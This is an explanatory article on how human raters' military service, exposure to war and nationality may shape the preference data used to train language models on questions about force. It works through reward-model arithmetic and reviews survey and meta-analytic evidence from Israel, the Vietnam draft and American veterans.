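# How the life experience of human raters shapes what AI models learn about violence and security

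## How raters' judgements enter a model, and which security questions are contested

Companies build a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, in two broad stages. They first train it to predict the next word across a vast body of existing writing. They then adjust it using judgements of its answers. Many of these judgements come from people paid by the company or its contractors. Raters compare or score the model's answers. Red-teamers write prompts meant to draw out harmful or wrong answers, and often rate the results too.

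Some raters have professional experience of violence. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes 25 red-teamers with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement, who tried to get a model's help with planning violent attacks. They put each prompt to two models, without knowing which was which, and marked the safer reply. The newer model won 65.1% of the comparisons, and OpenAI also used the data to refine its safeguards. The card reports no comparable team without those backgrounds, so the figure does not show whether other people would have marked the same replies as safe. Anyone who hires raters for this kind of work faces the broader question of whether military service, nationality or exposure to conflict (having witnessed, suffered or lost relatives to wartime violence, as a civilian or a soldier) changes people's judgements about force, and whether that change reaches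 the model.

### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a rater reads a prompt about a war and two answers that a model has generated, then picks one. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together form an item of preference data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models that preceded ChatGPT, describes the usual way of training a model with such data. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked the model's answers to some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

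To save time, contractors ranked between four and nine answers at once, so a single ranking of nine answers produced 36 pairwise comparisons. For most comparisons, no second contractor looked at the same answers, because a second opinion cost money.

The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. To fit those numbers to the raters' choices, developers usually rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

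P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores one point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, its chance is 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding five points to both scores doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

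The formula has no term for the rater. It assumes that all raters share one scale of value, so when two of them choose differently, it counts at least one choice as an error. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. The method has worked well on tasks where raters mostly agree.

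On a moral question about war it can hide a great deal. Say that 100 raters compare two answers about torture and 60 prefer answer A. Perhaps all 100 are unsure, and each would pick A six times in ten. Or perhaps 60 are veterans who would pick A every time and 40 are civilians who never would. The reward model ends up with the same gap either way, about 0.41 points. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result by Qin and colleagues: when raters are of different types, choices between pairs cannot reveal the mix of types, and a designer needs rankings of three or more answers. (A designer who writes down each rater's background can at least compare the groups she knows about. One who discards those records cannot recover them from the votes.)

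The last step can turn a modest majority among raters into nearly the model's only answer. Developers train the language model to earn high scores but penalise it for drifting far from its starting point. A setting that Halpern and colleagues call β determines how much the scores count relative to that penalty. If training works perfectly, it multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(β × the reward gap). With the 60–40 split above, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer ends up giving A 60% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 5 and 98% when β is 10.

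Many developers now use a shortcut called direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It drops the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that it therefore inherits the same problem of whose preferences count.

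It is hard to establish how much of this work people still do. AI systems now supply some of the choices, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released its full human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. People certainly still do some of the work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, reproduced in part by ConductAtlas, a site that compares platforms' policies, mentions workers who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Outsiders have little chance of learning how many of those workers have served in an army.

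### Who writes the prompts

Red-teamers have a separate kind of influence from raters, who can only judge answers to questions that somebody thought to ask. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) documented this influence in unusual detail in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly. The workers got a short list of example topics but otherwise chose their own, and the researchers encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. After each turn, a worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. They then trained a preference model on those picks and used it to train the assistant.

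So the same person wrote the question and judged the answer, and their history could affect either task. A former soldier might ask about conduct at a checkpoint, which most crowdworkers would never think to ask about, but rate the replies exactly as those crowdworkers would. Lambert says the field hasn't settled whether one person should do both jobs, and lists prompt-writing among the main uses of human labour today, since prompts determine the range of topics a model trains on.

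About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, so a few people's interests could decide how often a topic such as torture appeared in the data. Nobody can now check whether the workers' life experience affected which topics they chose. Ganguli and colleagues published survey results on the gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity, education and disabilities of 115 workers, but nothing on military service. They collected the answers anonymously, so they could not connect even the reported traits to the attacks.

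There is some evidence that people's backgrounds shape how they understand red-teaming. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, found that practitioners understood it differently depending on their disciplinary training. Those from reinforcement learning, for example, treated it as an exploration problem. But academic training is very different from military service, and the study concerns people who design red-teaming more than people who have lived through war.

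### Three prompts, and what raters may bring to them

A contested security question is a question about force, war, policing or defence on which informed people disagree because their values or loyalties differ. Plenty of questions about war do not fit that description. Compare these prompts:

1. The strike prompt: "Was yesterday's air strike on this town justified?", where the user names a real town in a current war. This is a question about a particular enemy.
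2. The torture prompt: "May soldiers torture a captured fighter to find out where the next attack will come?" It names no conflict, so it is a question about force in general.
3. The hospital prompt: "Does a hospital keep its legal protection if fighters store weapons in it?" This is a question of fact about force.

Anyone can look up the answer to the hospital prompt. Under Article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, a civilian hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, and then only after a warning has gone unheeded. The presence of small arms taken from wounded fighters and not yet handed in does not count as such an act. If two raters disagree about this rule, at least one of them is wrong, and a majority vote does not establish which. Even when raters pick the better answer, the model may still learn it wrong, because preference data record only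 which answer was judged better, as Lambert stresses, and both answers may misstate the rule.

The legal question in the torture prompt is easy, because the United Nations Convention against Torture allows no exceptions. Raters who know this can still disagree about whether torture could ever be right, since one gives more weight to the lives that the information might save and another to what is done to the prisoner, and no reference book can settle that disagreement. If veterans and civilians rate the answers differently, they disagree about what the model ought to value, and the model's answer will depend on how many of each the designer hires.

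The strike prompt also raises the question of which army carried out the strike. A rater who calls it justified but would condemn an identical strike by the other army is not applying a principle about air strikes. A designer who hires raters in one of the warring countries may get the opposite judgements from a designer who hires in the other. Partisanship may not explain all of the difference, because the two publics may have heard different accounts of who was in the building.

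A soldier or a war survivor may therefore bring knowledge, values and loyalty to the work of rating. Knowledge here means true beliefs that other raters lack, such as how much warning a hospital must get. Values are how much weight a person gives to lives, order or mercy, regardless of who is involved. Loyalty is a readiness to judge the same act differently depending on which side did it. One person can have all three. A former medic from a country at war might know the hospital rule by heart, hold stricter views on torture than most people, and excuse every strike by her own air force. A designer would presumably want the knowledge, have to decide what to do about the values, and want to guard against the loyalty.

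Experience does not guarantee knowledge, either. Soldiers can misremember a rule, and they know some weapons but not others. Other raters may lack relevant experience. When Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers asked for bomb-making instructions, the researchers were not sure the workers could tell a dangerous reply from a useless one.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest existing scheme. It traces disagreement among safety raters to three causes and recommends a remedy for each: better training for mistakes in carrying out the task, clearer wording for ambiguous policy, and deliberation for real differences in values. The scheme is useful, but it has no obvious place for a rater who understands the task completely and does not know the law of war. It also puts the torture prompt and the strike prompt in the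 same category, although a designer might reasonably want to represent her raters' values and cancel out their loyalties.

Two of their warnings apply here. The first is that clarifying a policy often means taking a side. For example, a rule against "justifying unlawful violence" looks clear until somebody has to say whether a recent strike was unlawful. The second is that asking raters for their reasons is an unreliable shortcut, because people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. A veteran may sincerely believe she based a choice on her knowledge of targeting when she had already made it out of loyalty.

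### Agreement between raters, and the chain from experience to model

The standard check on a set of ratings is inter-rater reliability, which measures how far raters agree beyond chance, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In its simplest form, it is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which used human comparisons to train models that summarise text, raters agreed 72% of the time. Two raters choosing at random between two summaries would agree 50% of the time, so the reliability is (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.44.

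Other statistics extend the idea to several raters and longer scales, and the choice of scale affects the result. When Ganguli and colleagues had people judge how far each attack had succeeded, reliability was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 once they reduced the scale to yes or no. People who share a background do not necessarily agree much either. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured reliability separately among men, women, liberals, conservatives, and Black and White raters scoring answers for toxicity. It was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group.

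Low agreement can come from tired raters, vague instructions or two camps with firm and opposite views, and the figure alone doesn't show which. High agreement can be more worrying, since raters who all served in one army might agree almost perfectly about the strike prompt. Screening can also produce agreement. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, which helps to keep out careless people but may also keep out dissenters. Discussion raises agreement on some tasks. In the work on summaries, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, but on about 95% of comparisons they had discussed. Discussion would probably help as much with the hospital prompt, but perhaps very little with the strike prompt.

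*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledged in 2022 that contractors' "personal history" might affect their value judgements. Military service or exposure to conflict can matter in this way only if the experience changes raters' attitudes, those attitudes change their ratings, and the ratings change the model.

The link from experience to attitudes is the easiest to assume, but selection makes it the hardest to prove. Selection means that the groups already differed before the experience, and that this difference helped decide who had it. Veterans, for example, may approve of force more than their neighbours do because they already did at eighteen and enlisted partly for that reason. Selection need not be a problem for a designer who only wants to predict how veterans will rate, but it is a serious one for a designer who wants to claim that service itself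 changed them.

Raters' attitudes, in turn, may never show up in their ratings. A policy rater, who applies a company's written safety policy, is told to leave personal views out. And if both answers to the torture prompt refuse in nearly the same words, the rater can't express a view by choosing between them.

Ratings may also fail to move the model, most simply because other raters outnumber the group that gave them. In an invented example, one rater in ten is a veteran, and veterans pick the more permissive answer to the torture prompt 60% of the time, while everyone else picks it 50% of the time. The pooled figure is 51%, and the reward gap shrinks from 0.41 points for veterans alone to 0.04. Yet with β at 10, an initially balanced model would still give the permissive answer about 60% of the time, and the rule for combining conflicting votes could raise or lower that figure. Ali and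 colleagues found that models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently, but their groups differed by gender, politics and ethnicity, and their prompts were about gender rather than war.

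## What military service does to views on the use of force

In a country with a volunteer army, veterans could rate answers about force differently from civilians simply because of who chooses to enlist. An American survey shows how much of a gap can come from who served. In *Militancy in the military*, Tomsich and Wintemute (2025) surveyed 12,947 adults in 2022, of whom 2,255 had served, and asked when force or violence would be justified for a political end. Among those who had served, 17.0% thought force or violence was usually or always justified to preserve the American way of life they believed in, compared with 11.5% of everyone else. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender, race, income, education, region, party and the chance that a man had been drafted, the gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to about half a point.

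Adjustment only accounts for traits that a survey measures. Two men of the same age, income and party may have felt very differently about fighting at eighteen. Tomsich and Wintemute mention extremist groups that urge their members to enlist for the training, a reason for enlisting that no ordinary questionnaire would pick up. Adjustment can also remove too much. If service makes people more conservative, then comparing veterans only with civilians of the same party hides part of the effect of service. The more convincing studies use cases where something close to chance decided who served or who fought, and there are good examples from Israel and the Vietnam War.

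### Two rival predictions

Many scholars have expected soldiers to be more cautious than others about using force, because people who have seen the harm war does, and might suffer it again, would treat it as a last resort. Grossman, Manekin and Miodownik (2013), in *The Political Legacies of Combat*, trace this idea to Samuel Huntington (1957) and Morris Janowitz (1960). The early evidence was mostly historical and mostly about senior officers.

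A rival view predicts that training and combat make force seem normal. Grossman and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Armies train recruits to be comfortable with force and to identify with the army's aims. Soldiers in an occupation meet the other side's civilians in tense and unequal circumstances, which tends to create prejudice. Danger raises support for aggression against whoever seems to pose it, and trauma may make people less willing to reconcile.

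These predictions conflict less than they seem to. The cautious view is mainly about whether to go to war, while much of the rival view is about how soldiers come to see the people they fought. Someone could easily be reluctant to start a war and still be unforgiving towards the enemy.

### Israeli conscripts and a medical score

Israel conscripts most Jewish men at eighteen, for three years. That largely removes the choice of whether to serve, but keen recruits can still seek out combat units. To account for this, Grossman and colleagues used the army's medical examination, in which a committee scores each recruit. Men who score A to D may serve in combat, and men who score E or F are given other jobs. The score depends on conditions such as chronic illness, allergies and poor hearing, and poor physical fitness alone does not rule a man out. Among the former soldiers they surveyed, 49% of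 those above the cutoff had spent more than a year in a combat role, compared with 6% of those below it.

This makes the score an instrument, meaning something that changes a person's chance of having an experience but has no other route to his opinions. The researchers compare everyone above the cutoff with everyone below it, whether or not they fought, and then scale up the difference:

effect of combat = (average view above − average view below) / (share who fought above − share who fought below)

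The denominator here is about 0.43, so if the two medical groups differ by 0.13 on an opinion scale, the estimated effect of combat is 0.13 / 0.43, or 0.30. This estimate applies to men whose medical score decided whether they fought, not to those who would have stayed out of combat anyway.

The method fails if healthier recruits already held different views. Grossman and colleagues found that men on either side of the cutoff came from homes with broadly similar income, politics and religion. They also surveyed about 400 teenagers who had their scores but had not yet enlisted, and found no significant political differences between the eligible and the ineligible. A common weakness is that the main sample came from an online panel where 19% of those invited took part, and it was somewhat more educated and less religious than the population.

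The survey took place in spring 2013 and covered 2,334 Jewish men in two groups. The 1,189 men in the earlier group enlisted between 1998 and 2003 and served around the time of the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000 and killed thousands of people. The 1,145 men in the later group enlisted between 2004 and 2009 and served mostly after Israel withdrew from Gaza in 2005, when ground troops saw less fighting.

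In the earlier group, combat lowered men's scores on a ten-question index of support for reconciliation by 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time (p = 0.081), which misses the usual 5% standard. The evidence on voting is stronger. Combat moved men's votes in the 2013 election 0.7 points to the right on a nine-point scale of parties (p = 0.031). The shift had been 0.4 points in the first election after they left the army, so it showed no sign of wearing off. Grossman and colleagues kept the main conclusions when they published the work as a journal article in 2015.

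They found no clear effect in the later group, which they explain by arguing that combat hardens people only once the violence is intense enough. This is plausible but not proven. In the earlier group, 31% of the men had seen an Israeli soldier injured or killed, compared with 25% in the later group, which is not a huge difference. Votes in the later group also leaned right, though not by a statistically significant amount. The later group was also less conciliatory overall, so combat may have had less room to harden its members' views.

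The effect of combat also depended on upbringing. Combat moved men from left-wing, centrist and moderately right-wing homes to the right. Men from far-right homes ended up to the left of non-combatants from similar homes, although this result depends more on the choice of statistical model. Combat therefore narrowed the range of opinion. If the same thing happened among raters, members of a team of ex-combatants would agree with each other unusually often.

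Grossman and colleagues also looked for the reason. Except among men from far-right homes, combat increased soldiers' agreement that only military force could overcome the Palestinians by 0.37 standard deviations (p = 0.065). It did not make them more afraid of terrorism or missiles. Combat soldiers from centrist or left-wing homes had more prejudice against Palestinians, but that result could easily be chance. These questions all concern a particular enemy in an ongoing conflict. They bear directly on the strike prompt and much less on the torture prompt.

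### The Vietnam draft lottery

In 1969 the United States began using a random lottery of birth dates to decide which young men to draft first. Erikson and Stoker's *Caught in the Draft* compares interviews with men from the high-school class of 1965 before and after the lottery. Men with low numbers, who would be drafted first, became more antiwar, liberal and Democratic than men with high numbers.

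Military service did not explain the effect, so this finding does not support the idea that serving makes people more cautious about using force. The men were reacting to the prospect of being sent to war. A rater who once spent a year waiting for a call-up might still be slightly influenced by that experience, but would correctly answer "no" when asked about military service.

The draft's effect on political attitudes may be faint by now. Green and Hyman-Metzger (2024) point out in *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites' Racial Attitudes* that the earlier work relied on 260 people and that the effects mostly faded by the 1980s. Green, Davenport and Hanson (2018) surveyed men who had been eligible for the draft and found no appreciable effect of draft risk some 45 years later, as they report in *Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes*.

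Green and Hyman-Metzger come closer to measuring the effect of service itself. They used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, and focused on 1,204 white men born between 1950 and 1952. A drafted birth date raised these men's chance of serving by 17.1 percentage points but had no detectable effect on party, ideology or vote. The average difference was about 0.014 standard deviations. Only about one man in six served because of the lottery, so the implied effect of service on those men is six times as large, but still only 0.08 standard deviations. Men with drafted birth dates did express less negative attitudes towards Black people, perhaps because they had served alongside them, but the researchers tested so many outcomes that this could be luck.

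The result makes it somewhat safer to adjust for party when comparing American veterans with civilians, since service doesn't seem to have changed people's party much. The result does not contradict the Israeli study, because the two groups had different experiences. Many Vietnam-era draftees never fought, the survey interviewed them up to five decades later, and their war was over. The Israelis had spent at least a year in combat roles, and their enemy was still the main issue in every election.

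### American veterans and political violence

About 15% of the people charged over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 had a military background, while veterans make up 7% of American adults. The surveys that followed disagree about whether veterans are more supportive of political violence than other Americans. Pape, Ruby and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Military Service on Support for Insurrection*, found veterans nearly twice as likely as similar non-veterans to hold strong "insurrectionist" views, meaning support for returning Donald Trump to the presidency by force. Pape and Ruby (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Right Wing Extremist Organization Propaganda on Radicalization*, a report for the US Air Force, give more detailed figures that also show more support among veterans. Tomsich and Wintemute found few differences between veterans and non-veterans,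 all smaller than seven points. Helmus, Brown and Ramchand (2023), in *Prevalence of Veteran Support for Extremist Groups and Extremist Beliefs*, a survey for the research organisation RAND, found veterans about as supportive of political violence as the public.

| Survey | People compared | Allowance for other differences | View measured | Served | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pape and Ruby | 843 veterans under 65; 820 non-veterans | Demographic matching | Force to restore Trump is justified | 12% | 7% |
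| Tomsich and Wintemute | 2,255 veterans and serving personnel of all ages; about 10,700 other adults | None in these percentages; adjusted gap 1.1 points, not significant | Violence to return Trump is usually or always justified | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Helmus and colleagues | Almost 1,000 veterans; earlier surveys of the public | None, and no significance tests | Support for political violence | 17.7% | 19.0% |

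Tomsich and Wintemute's stricter threshold, which counts only "usually" and "always" justified, does not explain the conflict with Pape and Ruby. Adding their figures for "sometimes justified" gives 9.1% of people who had served and 11.7% of everyone else, so the difference is still in the opposite direction from Pape and Ruby's. Age may explain some of the conflict, because Pape and Ruby left out everyone over 64 and many American veterans are older than that. Tomsich and Wintemute suggest this too, along with differences in survey weights, in methods of analysis, and in whether serving personnel were included.

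The difference in outcome also matters for raters. Pape and Ruby's measure of insurrectionist sentiment combines three questions, one of which is whether the 2020 election was stolen. The answer probably reflects loyalty to a politician more than any view about violence.

New America's *Are Veterans More Prone to Political Violence than Civilians?* (2023) reports that, in a January 2021 YouGov survey, veterans rejected political violence more readily than civilians did across a range of situations. Yet they viewed the people who stormed the Capitol more favourably, and were less likely to think the charges against them legitimate. If they rated AI answers in the same way, these veterans would mark down an answer that defended political violence in general but mark up one that excused the people who stormed the Capitol.

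Few of Tomsich and Wintemute's questions were about force outside politics, but those provide the closest evidence here on views of force in general. People who had served were 6.2 percentage points more likely to say force was usually or always justified in self-defence, and 5.3 points more likely to say so about stopping someone from injuring or killing another person. They were also 6.3 points more likely to expect to be armed in a situation where they thought political violence was justified, but no more likely to expect to threaten or shoot anyone.

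The surveys also conflict on combat. Tomsich and Wintemute compared 1,105 people with combat experience to others who had served and found no significant differences. Pape and Ruby found that combat experience was the only feature of service they examined that was associated with insurrectionist views; rank, for example, was not. Disillusionment and post-traumatic stress afterwards were also associated with those views. The conflict may be partly due to differing definitions of combat. Tomsich and Wintemute counted anyone who had served in a combat or war zone, which includes a mechanic who never left a large base, while Grossman and colleagues required more than a year in a combat role.

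### Regret, rank and the decision to fight

Travis Endicott, a political scientist and veteran, also objected to treating combat as a yes-or-no matter. *The more combat experiences that veterans endure, the less hawkish* (Dolan, 2020) describes Endicott's survey of 200 American veterans and 999 civilians. He asked whether people had witnessed the effects of roadside bombs, exchanged gunfire abroad, or seen enemy fighters, civilians or fellow soldiers die. About 43% of the veterans had experienced none of these, and 21% had experienced all five.

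Veterans as a whole were more hawkish on foreign policy than civilians. But among veterans who regretted things they had taken part in, those with more combat experiences were less willing to use force overseas. Only about 42 veterans had all five combat experiences, so the pattern depends on a small number of people. It is also unclear whether the regret or the caution came first, since someone who turns against a war for other reasons may come to regret fighting in it. Still, this is the best sign in the American surveys that cautious soldiers exist, and it suggests that they are a minority among veterans.

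Evidence of caution among veterans is easier to find for those in high office. Gelpi and Feaver (2002), in *Speak Softly and Carry a Big Stick?*, studied American disputes with other states from 1816 to 1992. When veterans made up a larger share of the executive branch and legislature, the United States was less likely to start a militarised dispute, but it used more force in the disputes it did start. This is a correlation, and periods with many veterans in office probably differ in other ways, such as following a large war. But it fits the idea that soldiers dislike both starting fights and using too little force once in one. Raters who thought this way would look dovish on prompts about whether to intervene and hawkish on prompts about how hard to strike.

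*Polarization versus professionalism* (Hanson and Knuppe, 2024) shows how far officers can differ from everyone else, including other veterans, on whether to send in the army. Hanson and Knuppe gave the same two scenarios to 800 American voters and 137 mid-career officers studying at the US Naval War College. In one, a crowd surrounds a state capitol to stop officials from certifying an election. In the other, protests over a statue turn violent after a police officer shoots someone. Averaged over both scenarios, 67% of voters would send in the army, compared with only 23% of officers.

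The officers were more in favour than voters of giving the police assault rifles and body armour, by 64% to 53%, but they objected to using soldiers for a job they thought belonged to the police. The researchers also varied at random which party the protesters supported. This made almost no difference to either group's answers, so the officers were applying a value rather than a loyalty, in the terms used earlier.

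This attitude was strongest among officers with more than 20 years of service. In the capitol story, 13% of them would send the army, compared with 28% of officers with shorter careers. Long service may teach the norm, or officers who reject it may leave or miss promotion, and the survey can't separate these explanations. Veterans among the voters supported deployment about as much as other voters. Designers who want "the military view" would therefore get opposite answers from officers at a staff college and veterans on a crowdwork site.

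Some of the officers wrote to the researchers to object that sending in the army would be illegal. They were wrong, because the law they cited has large exceptions and Hanson and Knuppe had written the stories to fit them. (Only about a fifth of the students invited took part, and they may have been the ones with firmer opinions.)

### What to expect from veterans who rate answers

"Veteran" is too coarse a label to predict much, and it covers different sorts of people in different countries. About three-quarters of Jewish men in Israel serve, while Arab citizens and ultra-Orthodox Jews are mostly exempt, so comparing Israeli veterans with non-veterans would largely mean comparing ethnic and religious groups. Asking Israeli raters whether they fought, when, and against whom would be more informative. In the United States, a designer would also want to know a rater's rank and length of service,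 and what the rater saw.

The largest shifts are likely on questions about an enemy the raters fought in a violent period. Grossman and colleagues estimate that 59% of non-combatants supported a conciliatory solution to the conflict, against 46% of ex-combatants. If raters chose between a conciliatory and a hard-line answer in those proportions, a reward model trained on the non-combatants would score the conciliatory answer 0.36 points higher than the hard-line one, and a reward model trained on the ex-combatants would score it 0.16 points lower. With β at 10, a model that began evenly balanced would then give the conciliatory answer 97% of the time if trained on the non-combatants' ratings and 17% of the time if trained on the ex-combatants'. Real ratings may not match survey answers so closely, but a 13-point difference in opinion is enough to reverse the model's usual answer if one group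 is above 50% and the other is below.

The American surveys suggest smaller differences on force in general, with veterans perhaps five or six points more accepting of defensive force. If veterans picked the permissive answer 56% of the time and everyone else split evenly, a model trained only on veterans would have a reward gap of 0.24 points. None of these surveys covered torture or tested whether veterans know the law of war better than civilians do. A soldier trained in that law might well be stricter about prisoners than a civilian is.

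## What exposure to war and nationality do to views on enemies, peace and force

Many people who have lived through a war never served in an army. Unlike volunteers, they did not choose the experience, which removes one source of selection bias. Others remain because armed groups often pick their victims, and people with money can leave before the shelling starts.

Barceló (2025), in *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence*, pooled 172 studies of war-affected people, covering more than 50 countries. People who had experienced wartime violence were consistently more hostile to the enemy they had faced, but their general views on politics and security were much like other people's. A war survivor's ratings might therefore differ from other raters' on the strike prompt, which concerns a real war, but be similar on the torture prompt, which names no conflict.

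### How Barceló pooled the studies

Most meta-analyses average the results that researchers have reported. Barceló went back to the raw data. A search that ended in July 2022 turned up 246 suitable studies, and Barceló obtained the data and code for 172 of them, re-ran each analysis with exposure and outcome on a common scale, and sorted the outcomes into 22 kinds. For each kind, Barceló then averaged the estimates with this model:

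y_ij = μ + u_j + w_ij + ε_ij

Here y_ij is estimate i from study j, and μ is the average effect of exposure. The term u_j is the difference between the true effect in study j and that average, w_ij allows for differences between estimates within one study, and ε_ij is sampling error. Including u_j allows for the wars in Uganda and Bosnia having different effects on people.

Barceló ran the model in three versions. The first used the statistical controls that the original researchers preferred, and the second used none. The third included only the "quasi-experimental" studies, which made up 27.6% of the total. Their designs come closer to isolating the effect of violence, often because exposure to it was close to random (as for the Israeli conscripts, whose exposure depended on a medical score). If selection explained the results, the effects should shrink in the third version.

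| Outcome | With controls | No controls | Quasi-experimental studies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonism towards wartime enemies | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Perceived threat from wartime enemies | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Distrust of the other group, or bias against it | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02, not significant |
| Identification with one's own group | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Trust in one's own group | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03, not significant |
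| Voting for one's own group | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Antagonism towards peace | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Hawkish security preferences | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

The effects on antagonism and perceived threat persisted in the quasi-experimental studies, so selection probably explains little of either. The effect on identification with one's own group fell by half but remained significant. The effect on voting looks large, but it comes from only three quasi-experimental studies. Barceló also checked whether a tendency to publish striking results had inflated the averages. After correcting for this, the effect on group identification was no longer significant in the version with controls, but the effect on antagonism stayed significant in every version.

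The effects did not clearly fade with time. The median study measured opinions 11 years after the violence, and later measurements gave results much like earlier ones, though only about a quarter of the studies measured opinions more than 20 years afterward. For attitudes to enemies, it made no difference whether people reported their own exposure or researchers took it from records. This helps designers, who will usually have only raters' own accounts of what they went through.

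Barceló used 313 estimates from 108 studies to examine how exposure to war relates to eight outcomes concerning general outlook, including authoritarian attitudes, extreme ideology, support for harsh punishment, and intolerance of minorities. Exposure was associated with slightly more mistrust of institutions, but this association was not significant in the quasi-experimental studies. Exposure had no significant effect on the other seven outcomes.

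"Hawkish security preferences" is the closest of the eight to a question about force in general, but not very close. Its survey items include whether defence is paramount and whether policing is the most important policy issue. A war could change someone's mind about torture without changing their answer to either.

On average, exposure to war did not increase "antagonism towards peace". This result is more surprising, because the items ask about peace talks and referendums, which usually involve a particular enemy, and people who dislike the enemy more would be expected to reject a deal more readily. Perhaps people who have suffered in a war also badly want it to end. A rater with this history might give a higher rating to an answer that blames the enemy for the war and have no objection to one that recommends negotiating. However, Israeli combat soldiers from the Second Intifada became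 less conciliatory, so the average may not hold for people who did the fighting.

### What an effect of 0.07 amounts to

An effect of 0.07 means that people who are one standard deviation higher in exposure are, on average, 0.07 standard deviations higher in antagonism. If half of a team of raters have lived through wartime violence, exposure is a yes-or-no trait with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between "no" and "yes" is then two standard deviations, so the two halves of the team differ in antagonism by about 0.14 standard deviations on average. If the team as a whole splits evenly on whether a hostile answer about the enemy is the better one, about 53% of the exposed raters would prefer it, compared with 47% of the others. If one rater were picked at random from each half, the exposed rater would be the more hostile of the two about 54% of the time.

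This is far too weak to predict much about an individual rater, but it could still matter to a model. If a developer trained a separate reward model on each half of the team, the one trained on the exposed raters would score the hostile answer 0.12 points above the alternative, and the other would score it 0.12 points below. If β, the weight that training puts on the reward scores, is 10, this gap multiplies or divides the odds of the hostile answer by exp(10 × 0.12), or about 3.3. A model that initially chose each answer half the time would then give the hostile answer 77% of the time after training on the exposed raters and 23% of the time after training on the rest. The effects of the two groups would roughly cancel out in a mixed team, so the risk comes mainly from hiring almost all raters from one group.

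### Cooperation that stops at the group

*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016), an earlier meta-analysis of nearly 20 studies, reached a more hopeful conclusion: people who had experienced more violence tended to cooperate more with others in their community after the war. In Sierra Leone, a survey of more than 10,000 households found that people whose families had been directly harmed in the civil war were 6.5 percentage points more likely than others to attend community meetings. They were also more likely to vote and to help maintain local roads.

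Some of the studies used games with real rewards, which avoid the problem that people may exaggerate their generosity. In one, people in Sierra Leone decided how to share rewards with an anonymous partner. Eight years after the violence, victims were less selfish than non-victims by 23 percentage points when the partner came from their own village. There was no comparable difference when the partner came from a distant village. Young street footballers who had lived through more intense violence were more generous than other players to their teammates, but not to their opponents, and received more yellow and red cards.

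Bauer and colleagues warned that their encouraging findings could have a downside. If war makes people kinder only to their own group, it may harden the divisions that led to the fighting. In 2016 they called this speculative because too few studies had looked at how people treated outsiders. They also described an exception in Tajikistan, where neighbours had fought each other and people who had suffered more violence trusted others in their own village less.

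In Barceló's larger collection of studies, people exposed to violence joined more community groups (an effect of 0.07), but they were no more likely to vote and no more trusting of people in general. The effect on altruism narrowly missed significance at 0.05, and in the quasi-experimental studies it was negative but not significant. A designer should not assume that raters who have suffered in a war will be more sympathetic to its victims on every side.

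### Terrorism and the days after an attack

Barceló left out terrorism outside wartime. *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (Godefroidt, 2022) covers it, drawing on 326 studies of more than 400,000 people, and its results look rather different. Terrorism correlated with hostility to other groups (0.126), which resembles the findings on war, but it also correlated with conservative views (0.131). Those views include support for stricter security that limits civil liberties, which is much closer to a view about force in general than to a view about a particular enemy.

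Godefroidt calls these effects small. In her example, terrorism moves a person who feels neutral about illegal immigrants about 7 points towards the cold end of a scale from 0 to 100. By the same arithmetic, Barceló's 0.07 would equal a shift of about 4 points.

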